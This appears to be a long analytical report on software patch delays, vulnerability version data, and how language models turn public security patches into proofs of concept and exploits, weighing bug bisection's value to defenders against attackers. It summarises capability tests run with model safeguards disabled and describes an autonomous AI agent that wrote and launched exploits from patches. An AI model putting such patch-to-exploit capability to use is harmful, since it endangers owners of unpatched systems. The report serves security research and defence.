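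Microsoft publishes most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month and issues the most urgent ones separately. Many organisations then install the update in stages, so a faulty one does not disable every computer at once. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages this process, as an example of fairly fast patching. They say it typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and it forces a restart on day 11.

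Microsoft can finish and test a Windows fix before anyone outside the company sees it, so the patch gap starts on release day. This gives Windows users one advantage over users of open-source software such as Firefox, where the gap has usually been open for weeks by release day.

Some machines cannot restart whenever an update arrives. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which often have fixed maintenance windows or uptime guarantees, or run software that only the manufacturer can change. If a factory stops its production line twice a year, a patch may wait nearly six months even if the vendor finished it in a day.

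Other products never get the fix because their support has ended. Shehada and Qian counted 114 cases in which Google stopped supporting a monthly Android kernel after the upstream fix was public but before that kernel had received it. In another 661 cases, support had ended before the fix existed. Each case pairs one vulnerability with one kernel release, and some of the older releases may never have contained the flaw. A device that still runs a vulnerable release can get the fix only by moving to a newer one, which its manufacturer may not offer.

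### What defenders do with a bug's origin

The most direct use of knowing a bug's origin is to decide whether a product is exposed, by checking its code for the bug-inducing commit. Shehada and Qian did this for the Android kernels. They found the commit that introduced each flaw, then looked for it or its equivalent in every branch to work out when each branch became vulnerable.

A team that maintains several branches can also use a bug's origin to decide which branches need a backport. In a 2018 message on the Linux kernel mailing list, a maintainer of the stable kernels described scripts that did this using the "Fixes:" line, which names the faulty commit. He said he missed fewer patches with the scripts than when he had checked by hand. The kernel documentation now tells developers that they needn't list the stable versions that should get a fix if the stable team can derive them from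 that line.

Such scripts cannot help when the line is missing. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that maintainers had software to identify upstream bug fixes, but no automatic way to tell whether a given branch needed them. Language-model bisection could fill much of that gap by finding the commit that introduced each bug.

#### Errors in public version data

Knowing a bug's origin can also help correct public records. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the largest public collection of vulnerability reports, lists the affected versions for each CVE number. *LLM-Enhanced Static Analysis for Precise Identification of Vulnerable OSS Versions* (Cheng, Shar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the NVD often lists every version released before the vulnerability was reported, or only the versions mentioned in the report.

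The NVD listed only version 2.3.0 of the image library OpenJPEG as affected by CVE-2018-5785, but when the researchers checked by hand, they found the flaw in every version from 2.1.1 to 2.3.0. Anyone who ran version 2.2.0 and relied on the database would have concluded that they had nothing to fix.

Cheng and colleagues found 134 such errors in NVD reports while testing their tool, Vercation, on 74 vulnerabilities in 11 C and C++ projects. They had labelled 10,476 combinations of vulnerability and version by hand, so the error rate was about 1.3%. That rate probably understates how unreliable the database is, because each vulnerability came with about 140 versions on average, and many of those must have been easy to classify. However, the 134 errors are individual wrong versions, and a single bad record can contain many of them. Errors are common enough to matter, but this count is a poor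 guide to how many records contain one.

Linux kernel developers maintain and correct their own CVE records. In February 2026, maintainer Sasha Levin added a ".vulnerable" file to the entry for CVE-2026-23215, according to the kernel CVE team's log. The team uses these files to record which commit introduced a flaw. A bisection tool could suggest such corrections for a person to check.

#### False alarms

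Vulnerability scanners compare the software on a machine with public lists of affected versions. If a list includes versions that don't have the flaw, the scanner raises false alarms, and engineers spend time investigating flaws their product doesn't have. This is a serious burden for anyone who ships Linux, because the kernel team assigns CVE numbers to so many fixes.

Yocto, a toolkit that manufacturers use to build Linux for their devices, keeps a list of kernel CVEs that its checker can ignore because they do not apply to the kernel version in use. Marko (2025), in *linux/cve-exclusion*, updated this list using data from the CVE Program. He noted that many records lack the original commit for the fix, so the list may name the wrong version as the first one with the fix. In this case, the errors did not change which CVEs the checker ignored.

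Using a bisection tool to dismiss alarms is riskier than using it to find missed patches, because even the best tools sometimes pick too recent a commit as the bug's origin, which makes a vulnerable version look safe. A person should probably check the tool's result before anyone uses it to skip a security fix.

### When the fix already names the origin

Kernel developers have used the "Fixes:" line for more than a decade. A patch posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (2014) proposed documenting it as the preferred way to show which earlier bug a patch repairs.

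To check how reliable "Fixes:" lines are, Li and colleagues took 50 commits that these lines identified as the source of bugs, each with an input known to trigger the bug. They ran the inputs on versions of Ubuntu that contained the identified commit but not the fix, and 45 of the 50 inputs triggered the bug. This confirms that those versions were vulnerable, but the bug might have existed before the identified commit. The manual check in *LLMBisect*, which corrected 11 of 200 lines, is better evidence of how often the lines identify the right commit.

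Missing "Fixes:" lines are the bigger problem. About 40% of the patches in the long-term branches had neither a "Fixes:" line nor the other common hint, a line asking the stable team to consider the patch. Patches with either hint tended to arrive sooner. In the long-term branch for version 5.15, 81% of the patches that arrived in order had a hint, compared with 26% of those that arrived late and out of order.

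Adding the missing origins would probably help, since maintainers say they consult these lines, but it may not be enough to make the late patches arrive on time. Li and colleagues counted two hints together, the name of the old commit and a direct request to the stable team, and the request may have more effect. Developers may also be more careful to add hints to important patches, which maintainers would have hurried along anyway.

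A bug with a known origin can still stay open downstream if nobody acts on that information. Ubuntu and Oracle sometimes copied a patch directly from upstream that the corresponding long-term branch lacked. Li and colleagues examined the patches of this kind with a "Fixes:" line in the commit message, which identifies the commit that introduced the bug. In 21% to 35% of cases, depending on the distribution version, the long-term branch contained the faulty commit and so needed the patch too.

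The kernel's CVE records have the same limitation. In a security mailing-list thread hosted by Openwall (2024), a developer at a small company offered to help with backports for kernel 5.10. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, replied that the team's records list where each flaw entered and where developers fixed it, as far as the team knows. A simple search therefore finds flaws that entered 5.10 and remain unfixed there, but someone still has to write the backports.

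### The claim that bisection makes fixing 2.23 times faster

*LLMBisect* states that automated bisection can speed up downstream bug fixing, by an average factor of 2.23 for Google's codebase. It cites a news article about the kernel project taking over assignment of its own CVE numbers, but the figure comes from *Reducing Time-To-Fix For Fuzzer Bugs*, a 2021 paper by Abreu, Ivančić and colleagues on a rather different subject.

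Google tests its software by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs to see which ones make it fail. When an input caused a crash, a service ran it on older versions of the code until it found the change after which the crash first appeared. The service then identified that change in the bug report and notified the person who had made it. Over about a year, developers fixed bugs in Google's proprietary code 2.23 times faster on average when they had this help.

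Those developers were writing new fixes for their own code, whereas a downstream vendor already has the fix and needs to find out whether to apply it. The service also relied on a crashing input, not a patch, and used no language model. Even for writing fixes, the number may be somewhat inflated, because the service reported only changes made within six months of the bug report, and recent bugs may be easier to fix than old ones.

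The paper has some evidence closer to downstream patching. Google keeps copies of outside open-source projects, and its developers often fix bugs in them by importing a newer version of the whole project. When Abreu and colleagues included these copies, the effect on the share of bugs fixed ranged by month from a 4% decline to a 62% improvement. They think large projects that Google updated on a fixed schedule probably caused the weak months. If so, knowing which change caused a bug made little difference when the repair had to wait for the next scheduled import.

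A later study supports the general idea that bisection helps people write fixes. *How Well Industry-level Cause Bisection Works in Real-world* (2024) examines 1,070 kernel bugs from Syzbot, Google's automated testing service for the Linux kernel. Only a third of Syzbot's bisection results were correct, but the correct ones were associated with shorter fixing times. Like the Google study, it measured how quickly developers repaired the original code, and neither study estimates how much sooner downstream users would get a patch.

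### Which delays better version data can shorten

The Pixel results suggest that much of the delay on phones has other causes. When Google's monthly kernels received a fix, they typically got it within about three weeks, and most of the 181 days came afterwards. Shehada and Qian also measured the delay from the day the CVE record became public, when anyone following those records could have known about the flaw, and the median fell only to 149.5 days.

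Publicity may have sped up fixes a little. Fixes for two widely publicised vulnerabilities reached Pixel phones a median of 96 days after a repaired version of the phone's kernel line was available, compared with 161 days for the others. The two groups had only three and five cases, so the difference could easily be chance. Even 96 days is a long time to wait for a fix that is already in a suitable kernel, and uncertainty about which versions are affected is unlikely to explain most of the delay.

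Shehada and Qian suggest that some fixes waited for a routine update because nothing marked them as urgent. Only 3 of their 17 vulnerabilities had appeared in Google's security bulletins. A bisection tool would not have given that warning, since a list of affected versions doesn't show how dangerous a flaw is.

| Cause of delay | What better version data can do |
|---|---|
| Maintainers overlook a fix | Show which branches contain the flaw and lack the fix |
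| Nobody knows whether a product is exposed | Settle the question, if the data are correct |
| A team copies patches only in batches | Identify fixes worth copying early |
| Backporting and testing | Spare the work on branches that never had the flaw |
| Release schedules and staged rollouts | Very little |
| Fixed maintenance windows | Help an operator decide whether an early shutdown is worthwhile |
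| Support has ended | Warn the owner, but not provide a fix |

Bisection is therefore most useful to organisations that maintain many versions and have more patches than they can examine. It could save them a lot of work, especially on fixes without a "Fixes:" line. It will help much less when a phone manufacturer already has the fix but is slow to ship it.

An owner who is warned about a bug in an unsupported device can still replace the device or disconnect it from the network. But public data are likely to be worst for these devices. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the CVE team doesn't assign numbers to issues found in kernel versions that are no longer supported, so the owner may have no record to look up.

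## What can attackers already do with a public patch?

Devices can wait months for a fix, and attackers don't need bug bisection to exploit the flaw in the meantime. The version just before the fix always contains the flaw, so an attacker can install that version, then develop and test an attack without knowing which commit introduced the flaw. The skilled work of turning a patch into an exploit used to hold attackers back.

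### Exploits from patches before 2026

Turning a public patch into a working exploit often took weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, in which 16 of 25 N-day vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks.

Researchers automated part of the work long before language models could help. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues compared five Microsoft programs before and after a security update and automatically generated inputs that attacked the old versions, in some cases within minutes. Their approach suited fixes that add an input check, like the fix to the invented library. Their definition of "exploit" was broader than this report's, so some of their results would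 count here only as proofs of concept.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested language models on 15 known flaws (called "one-day" or "N-day" vulnerabilities), many of them in websites and web software. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 when it had the CVE description, but only one without it. None of the other models they tested exploited any.

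Fang and colleagues gave the agent a plain-English description of each vulnerability, which is easier to use than a patch. The agent could also search the web, where it may have found exploit code written by others. Still, its successful exploits fell from 13 to 1 without the description. This suggests that GPT-4's main difficulty was finding the flaw, and a patch shows an attacker where to look.

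### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues gave language models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. They chose fixes to the engine because real attacks on browsers most often start there. For each fix, a model received the code changes, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and no written description of the flaw. The researchers also removed the developers' test for each bug because it could have shown how to trigger the bug.

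Six Anthropic models made three attempts at each of 18 bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a proof of concept for 2 of them, Opus 4.8 for 11, and Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, for 14. Mythos Preview needed about 12 minutes for its first proof of concept, 40 minutes for its thirteenth, and about three hours for its fourteenth.

The models then tried to turn these crashes into exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight, Opus 4.8 with two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with one each. The first exploit took Mythos Preview just under an hour. Mozilla had published the fix for that bug 18 days before releasing the repaired version of Firefox, so an attacker with this model could have had a working exploit for more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the repair.

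All eight exploits took about 12 hours in total. These times somewhat understate how long an attacker would typically need, because each is the fastest of three attempts, and the totals appear to be calculated as if the attacker works on every bug at once.

The researchers ran three models 50 times on each of 18 bugs to measure their reliability. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept every time for 7 of the bugs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so the main drawback of a less reliable model is that it costs more to use.

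The biggest limitation is that Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine outside the full browser, and the eight exploits took control only of the engine. Firefox puts further barriers between a web page and the rest of the computer, and an attacker would usually need at least one more flaw to get past them. The researchers had also picked out the security fixes in advance, whereas someone watching Mozilla's public code would have to recognise them among many ordinary changes.

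#### Windows

Windows is a harder test because compiled files lack the names and comments that make source code readable. Xiao and colleagues tested their models on patches for 21 Windows kernel vulnerabilities from January and February 2026. Every model's training data ended before then, so none could have memorised the answers. The models received the compiled files from before and after each patch, and public material such as Microsoft's short advisory.

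Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept that crashed Windows for 18 of the 21 flaws, within six hours and for about $2,200. Opus 4.8 did this for 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 for 13 each. Only Mythos Preview went on to build exploits. It built eight, for $15,700 in total or about $2,000 each, and every one gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

All 21 flaws are also local, so the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. Such an exploit is useful as the second stage of an attack, for example after someone has stolen a password or persuaded an employee to open a malicious file.

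Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to exploitation. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to change how it rates flaws. The crashes these proofs of concept caused are weak evidence for this, because Microsoft was rating the likelihood of exploitation. One of the eight full exploits is stronger evidence, because it used a flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

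The researchers turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models for both the Firefox and Windows work. The results therefore show what the models can do without safeguards, which may be more than a paying customer could get them to do.

### The Linux kernel

Until recently, there was little sign that language models could handle the Linux kernel. In the semi-final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated security tools, only one team solved the kernel task, and the organisers left the kernel out of the final. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) recounts this history and reports much better results.

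One experiment used 100 vulnerabilities from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers to demonstrate exploits against the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, an agent was given the fix and the kernel as it stood one commit earlier, and had to make that kernel crash. The agent succeeded on 56 in a single run using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and on 47 using GPT-5.1 Codex, set to reason less. Attempts with Codex Max took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average, including the failures.

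The researchers then reran the failed cases until no more succeeded, which raised the total to 64. That total is probably the better guide to what an attacker could do, since an attacker can also keep retrying at $4 per attempt.

Here too, the models may have memorised answers, because KernelCTF publishes exploit code for many of its cases. However, the success rate stayed above 50% for bugs reported after the models' training data ended.

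An automatic script counted any kernel crash as a success. For the better model, the researchers also read the records of each successful run to confirm that it had triggered the right flaw and hadn't cheated. But their kernels included a checker that reports memory errors as soon as they happen, and some of the same inputs might do nothing noticeable on an ordinary machine. The agent didn't have to write exploits, so the 56% and 64% are success rates for proofs of concept only.

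### JavaScript packages

Success rates were higher in tests on JavaScript packages, which are reusable components for building websites and other software. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a fix, infers the flaw, and writes a proof of concept. The tool uses failed attempts to revise its instructions to the model.

The tool succeeded on 58.4% of 190 known vulnerabilities with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and on 85.3% with Qwen3.7-Plus, a much newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The average cost was between 3 and 25 cents per vulnerability.

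| How the model was used | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the model | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Simpler version of the tool | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| Full version of the tool | 58.4% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the newer model. With a direct request and no special software, it solved 77.9%, well above the full tool's result with the older model. The simpler version of the tool reached 85.3%, and the full version did slightly worse. An attacker with a recent model may therefore gain little from a specialised tool like this, and withholding such tools would do little to stop them.

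Some of the 190 flaws are years old, so the models may have seen solutions in training. A proof of concept for a package also doesn't show that any particular website is vulnerable, because the website may never pass a visitor's input to the faulty function. But some of these flaws let an attacker run commands, and for those a working proof of concept may already be most of an exploit.

Tran and colleagues also examined 26,803 CVE records that link to a patch on GitHub, to see how often a fix becomes public before its record does. For 97.1% of them, the developers had committed the fix before the record came out. The median delay was 18 days. The mean was 147 days, probably because some flaws get a CVE number long after they are fixed. Some projects may warn their users in other ways before the CVE record comes out.

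### Compiled programs

Pu and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both gave their models source code. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents can do with only compiled programs, the form in which most users receive updates. Its 100 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in 53 open-source projects. The agent got the versions of the program from before and after the update, but no source code or description of the flaw.

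The researchers again scored proofs of concept and exploits separately. An exploit had to break into a running copy of the old version of the program and retrieve a secret. The researchers read the agents' work and rejected any secrets obtained by cheating.

| Agent and model | Proofs of concept | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
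| Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

The first two agents were almost equally good at triggering flaws, but Codex exploited more than three times as many as the other. How well a model produces crashes is a poor guide to how well it writes exploits.

The main test also left out several standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. When the researchers turned them on and retested Codex on the 20 tasks it had completed, it succeeded on only two. They didn't retest the 80 tasks it had failed. If it failed those again, its success rate with the protections on would be about 2%.

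Modern protections don't always stop language models, since Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits had to get past those of the Windows kernel. The two studies used different models, programs and protections, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

#### How much the patch helps

Wijayadi and colleagues also tried to measure how much the patch itself contributes. They ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the repaired version of the program. It exploited two without the repaired version and five with it. This is the right comparison for judging how much a fix helps attackers, but a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

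The agent also didn't always exploit the flaw that the developers had fixed. Sometimes the comparison helped it reject a flaw that was no use for an attack and find a different one in the old version. The median update changed about 1,000 lines, so the updates contained many changes besides the repair.

### What the experiments have in common

| Study | Fixes tested | Proofs of concept (best result) | Exploits (best result) |
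|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 18 for Firefox | 14 | 8, on the JavaScript engine alone |
| Xiao and colleagues | 21 for the Windows kernel | 18 | 8, starting from an ordinary account |
| Pu and colleagues | 100 for the Linux kernel | 56 in one run, 64 with repeats | Not tested |
| Tran and colleagues | 190 for JavaScript packages | 162 | Not scored separately |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | 100 for compiled programs | 88 | 20, or 2 with standard protections |

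In every study, the best models produced a proof of concept for more than half of the fixes. Where researchers reported the cost, it was usually a few dollars or less. Exploits were less common and much more expensive. Success rates also rose quickly with newer models. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.5, released only about half a year before Xiao and colleagues published their study, triggered 2. Results from even slightly older models may therefore understate what attackers can do now.

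None of the experiments included a bisection step. The agent worked on the version just before the fix, so it didn't need to determine how far back the flaw went, though some of the Linux fixes presumably named the bug-inducing commit in a "Fixes:" line. An attacker can also get a rough idea of which other versions are vulnerable by running a proof of concept on them, but it may fail on an old version for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

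### Why a negative time to exploit says little about patches

Experiments show what is possible, but not how quickly real attackers move. The most widely quoted measure of that speed is Mandiant's mean time to exploit, the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack. An attack that comes before the patch counts as a negative number of days.

The mean time to exploit a vulnerability was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It fell to 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and to five days in 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that it was minus seven days in 2025.

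The mean time to exploit is negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before there is a patch to study. Faster patch diffing can't push the mean below zero, so the negative figure doesn't show that attackers now turn patches into exploits almost instantly. In 2023, 97 of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities that Mandiant analysed were zero-days and 41 were N-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

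Suppose, for example, that attackers exploit ten flaws, seven of which are zero-days. If they attack the seven 13 days before the patch and the other three 7 days after it, the mean is:

(7 × −13 + 3 × 7) / 10 = −7 days

Now suppose that they attack the zero-days 22 days before the patch and the N-days 28 days after it:

(7 × −22 + 3 × 28) / 10 = −7 days

Attackers take four times as long to exploit a patched flaw in the second case, but the mean time to exploit is the same. The mean can also fall because zero-days make up a larger share of the total, or because investigators discover that a few attacks began earlier than they had thought.

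Attackers were probably also getting faster at exploiting patched flaws. Help Net Security gives this as a second reason for the drop in 2023, but measuring the speedup would require a separate figure for N-days. Kutscher attributes the figure of minus seven to exploitation that routinely happens before a patch exists. Faster patching wouldn't have stopped those first attacks, though it would help against any that came after the patch.

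### VulnCheck's figures for early 2026

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known vulnerabilities, dates exploitation relative to the publication of the CVE record instead of the patch. It recorded 495 vulnerabilities with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day the CVE record was published, down from 28.93% in 2025.

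In Tran and colleagues' sample, the fix was usually public before the CVE record, typically by more than two weeks. Some of the attacks that came before the CVE record may therefore have exploited flaws that already had a public patch, rather than zero-days.

The median time from the CVE record to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The drop may mean that attackers are speeding up, but both figures are far longer than the minutes or hours that models need to work on a patch. If many attackers were using models to exploit fresh patches, there would probably be more attacks in the first weeks. Garrity found about 200 vulnerabilities with known exploitation within 31 days of publication, close to the 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

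The number of CVE records grew by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities grew by only 10%, so attackers were exploiting a smaller share of published flaws. Garrity concludes that people have overhyped AI's effect relative to the evidence so far, though he warns that signs of an attack often surface long after the flaw becomes public.

The results depend heavily on which list of exploited flaws one uses. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of five days, down from 8.5, for flaws to reach the catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy systems. The date CISA adds a flaw also isn't the date of the first attack.

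Counts of published exploits are also an unreliable measure of what attackers can do. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers, and the number of such vulnerabilities with an exploit rose 16.5% from the previous year. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or didn't work.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Most successful intrusions that Mandiant investigated still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, similarly concluded that AI-assisted attacks had become more visible in the first half of 2026 but mostly added to methods that attackers already used.

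In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Google team that tracks attackers, reported the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believed someone had developed with AI. The exploit targeted a flaw that had no patch, so the case is not evidence about patch diffing.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, reports that AI was "measurably changing the pace" of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents that can carry out much of an attack themselves. Many of the attackers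 had combined freely available attack software with cheap open models.

The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. The changes were in the attacks' speed, scale, persistence and cost. This fits the experiments fairly well, since a model working from a patch does something human experts could already do, but faster and for less money. However, the old weaknesses presumably include weak passwords and badly configured systems as well as missing patches, so we can't tell from the NCSC's statement how many of the attacks exploited patched flaws.

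It doesn't contradict VulnCheck's figures either. Garrity's data end in June, and the rise that the NCSC describes began in September.

#### An attack system that started from patches

Google's researchers have since found a case of attackers using AI to turn patches into exploits. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' growing use of systems in which several AI agents work together. One of these, exploit_agent, was running on a server that its operators had left exposed to the internet. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that exploit_agent watched popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each one fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit, all without human involvement.

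Web applications are relatively easy to attack using a public patch. Many are distributed as readable source code, and exploiting their flaws often doesn't require getting past the memory protections that stopped most of Codex's exploits. They are also common targets. A third of the newly exploited vulnerabilities in Garrity's data were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins.

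This system is better evidence about patches than any of the statistics, because the researchers found the software that was reading the patches. Investigators who see an attack on a patched flaw usually can't tell where the exploit came from. The attacker may have derived it from the patch, bought it, or copied it from a public website. The WannaCry attackers used a stolen exploit. But we can't tell from one system how common attacks derived from patches are or how often they succeed.

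## Does bug bisection help defenders more than attackers?

Bug bisection probably helps defenders more than attackers where products get patched. Defenders need it to find out which of their own versions to repair. It could also help attackers choose targets, but they don't need it to write an exploit. The defenders' advantage shrinks, and can reverse, when many copies will never get the fix.

No published study appears to have measured whether bug bisection helps defenders more than attackers. Studies of bisection tools measure accuracy and cost, not how many attacks the tools prevent or enable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the broader question of how to steer AI's effects towards defence as open. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from older research on what happens when someone publishes a vulnerability.

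### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose comparing what attackers and defenders gain from published knowledge by asking whether each side would have obtained it anyway and whether each can use it. Publishing knowledge that attackers already have or can't apply does little extra harm.

Suppose a company ships the hypothetical message library in ten products, each with a different version. For this one bug, the company must correctly determine whether each product is affected. If upstream developers fix 300 security bugs a year in the code it uses, it must do this 3,000 times, and wrongly marking a product "not affected" can leave it vulnerable for years. An attacker needs only one vulnerable product and a working exploit for it.

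An attacker can often find out whether a router is vulnerable by buying one and trying the exploit. The manufacturer could test its products the same way, but a failed test doesn't prove that a version is safe. An attacker whose test fails can move on to another target.

The main reason to think that bisection favours defenders is that they have far more questions to answer than attackers do, and find it harder to answer them by experiment.

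Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, a range of ability they call a "Goldilocks zone". For bisection, this zone used to be rather narrow, because someone who could write a kernel exploit could usually read the code's history too, and someone who could do neither had no use for a list of vulnerable versions. Models that write exploits probably widen the zone, since an unskilled attacker may now have a working exploit without knowing which products it works on.

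### How bisection could help attackers

The most worrying cases are vulnerable versions that no advisory lists. For example, an attacker who traced the OpenJPEG flaw would learn that version 2.2.0 was also vulnerable, although the public database named only 2.3.0. A defender running 2.2.0 who relied on that database wouldn't know to look for the flaw.

Bisection could also help attackers rank their targets. A flaw that entered the code ten years ago is probably in more products than one from last spring, and more of those products are likely to be out of support. An attacker who knows when a bug was introduced can estimate this before buying any equipment. This helps only modestly with a well-known bug, because other people will soon publish lists of the affected products, but it helps more with obscure bugs that nobody else has examined.

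Scale makes both problems worse. At about 4 cents per bug, the cheapest agent could go through 10,000 past fixes for about $400. Most of the results would be useless to an attacker, who needs only a few good ones. The most valuable would be old flaws that were fixed upstream but remain in a widely used branch because its maintainers overlooked the fix. Maintainers could find the same gaps with the same search, but they would then have to repair all of them.

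Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders. Even at the accuracy that *LLMBisect* reports, a company that relied on the tool alone would sometimes skip a fix it needed. A wrong result usually means one failed attempt for an attacker, so a tool may become useful for attack before it is accurate enough for defenders to trust without checking.

Finally, defenders may not act on what they learn, and many owners of unsupported devices will never see a list of vulnerable versions.

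### What research on disclosure suggests

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) asked whether someone who discovers an unknown flaw should report it. Reporting leads to a patch, but the patch also alerts attackers to the flaw, and they then attack machines that haven't installed it. Rescorla calls the cost of those attacks C_pub.

If the finder stays silent, there is some probability, p, that a malicious person will discover the flaw independently. Attackers then use it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public and the usual attacks follow. Even if every rediscovery is malicious, reporting lowers the expected cost of attacks only if:

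p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a fifth as much damage as public ones, for example, disclosure reduces total damage only if p, the chance that someone else would find the same flaw, is above 1/1.2, or about 83%. Rescorla found little evidence in vulnerability records that researchers were using up the supply of flaws. If the supply is very large, two people are unlikely to find the same flaw, so p is small. He concluded that the data didn't show that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities was worth the effort.

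This conclusion was controversial. Ozment (2005) estimated in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that the supply of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system was shrinking. He later found with a larger data set that the decline started later and was slower than he had thought.

Most uses of bisection don't depend on who was right, because once an open-source fix is public, nobody can choose to keep the vulnerability secret and attackers can already read the patch. Whether bisection helps defenders then depends on how it changes C_pub. Rescorla points out that C_pub falls when patching is faster and rises when attackers can quickly develop malicious software from patches. Bisection can speed up patching, but it does little to help anyone write the malicious software.

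Rescorla also cites a finding by Browne and colleagues that break-ins stay fairly rare while attackers have only a description of a flaw, then rise dramatically once they have a tool to exploit it. A list of affected versions is much closer to a description than to a tool. But the finding is about human attackers two decades ago, and the distinction is less reassuring when a model can turn a description into a tool.

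Rescorla's inequality does apply to an old fix that everyone has overlooked. Suppose a bisection tool shows that a kernel branch has had a flaw for six years and never received the fix. If no attacker has noticed, publishing this result is much like disclosing a new vulnerability, and p becomes the chance that an attacker would have noticed that the fix was missing anyway. That chance is probably rising, because attackers can use the same cheap tools. But it may still be low for a little-used branch, and then it would be better to prepare the backport before announcing that the fix is missing.

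#### When openness helps

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that whether disclosure helps security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships". These slogans seem to contradict each other, but he argued that each is right in some settings.

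| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Much help to defenders | Open source | Information sharing |
| Little help to defenders | Public domain | Military |

Bisecting a new, well-publicised fix belongs under "open source" because it helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers already know about the flaw and can test for it, while downstream maintainers still need to know which branches to repair. A result showing that an unlisted but supported version is vulnerable is closer to "information sharing", because it helps both sides a lot. For a device that nobody will ever repair, the result starts to look like a military secret, because it helps attackers more than defenders.

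Swire found that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many outside users, nobody can order them to act, and nobody can inform the friendly ones without also informing attackers. Most open-source software meets these conditions. The volunteers who maintain the invented library have no list of the companies that copied it, so they can't quietly warn the router manufacturer.

He also argued that secrecy works poorly against attackers who can easily probe a defence many times. That suggests bisection reveals less to attackers about a cheap router, which anyone can buy and test, than about a hospital scanner or factory controller, which few attackers can practise on. Unfortunately, the second group also includes many of the machines that are hardest to patch.

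#### How vendors and attackers respond

Information helps only if vendors act on it, and some evidence suggests that disclosure makes them act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) found that disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If that chance stayed constant, an average wait of 50 days would fall to about 20. Open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones, and vendors in general were quicker to fix severe flaws.

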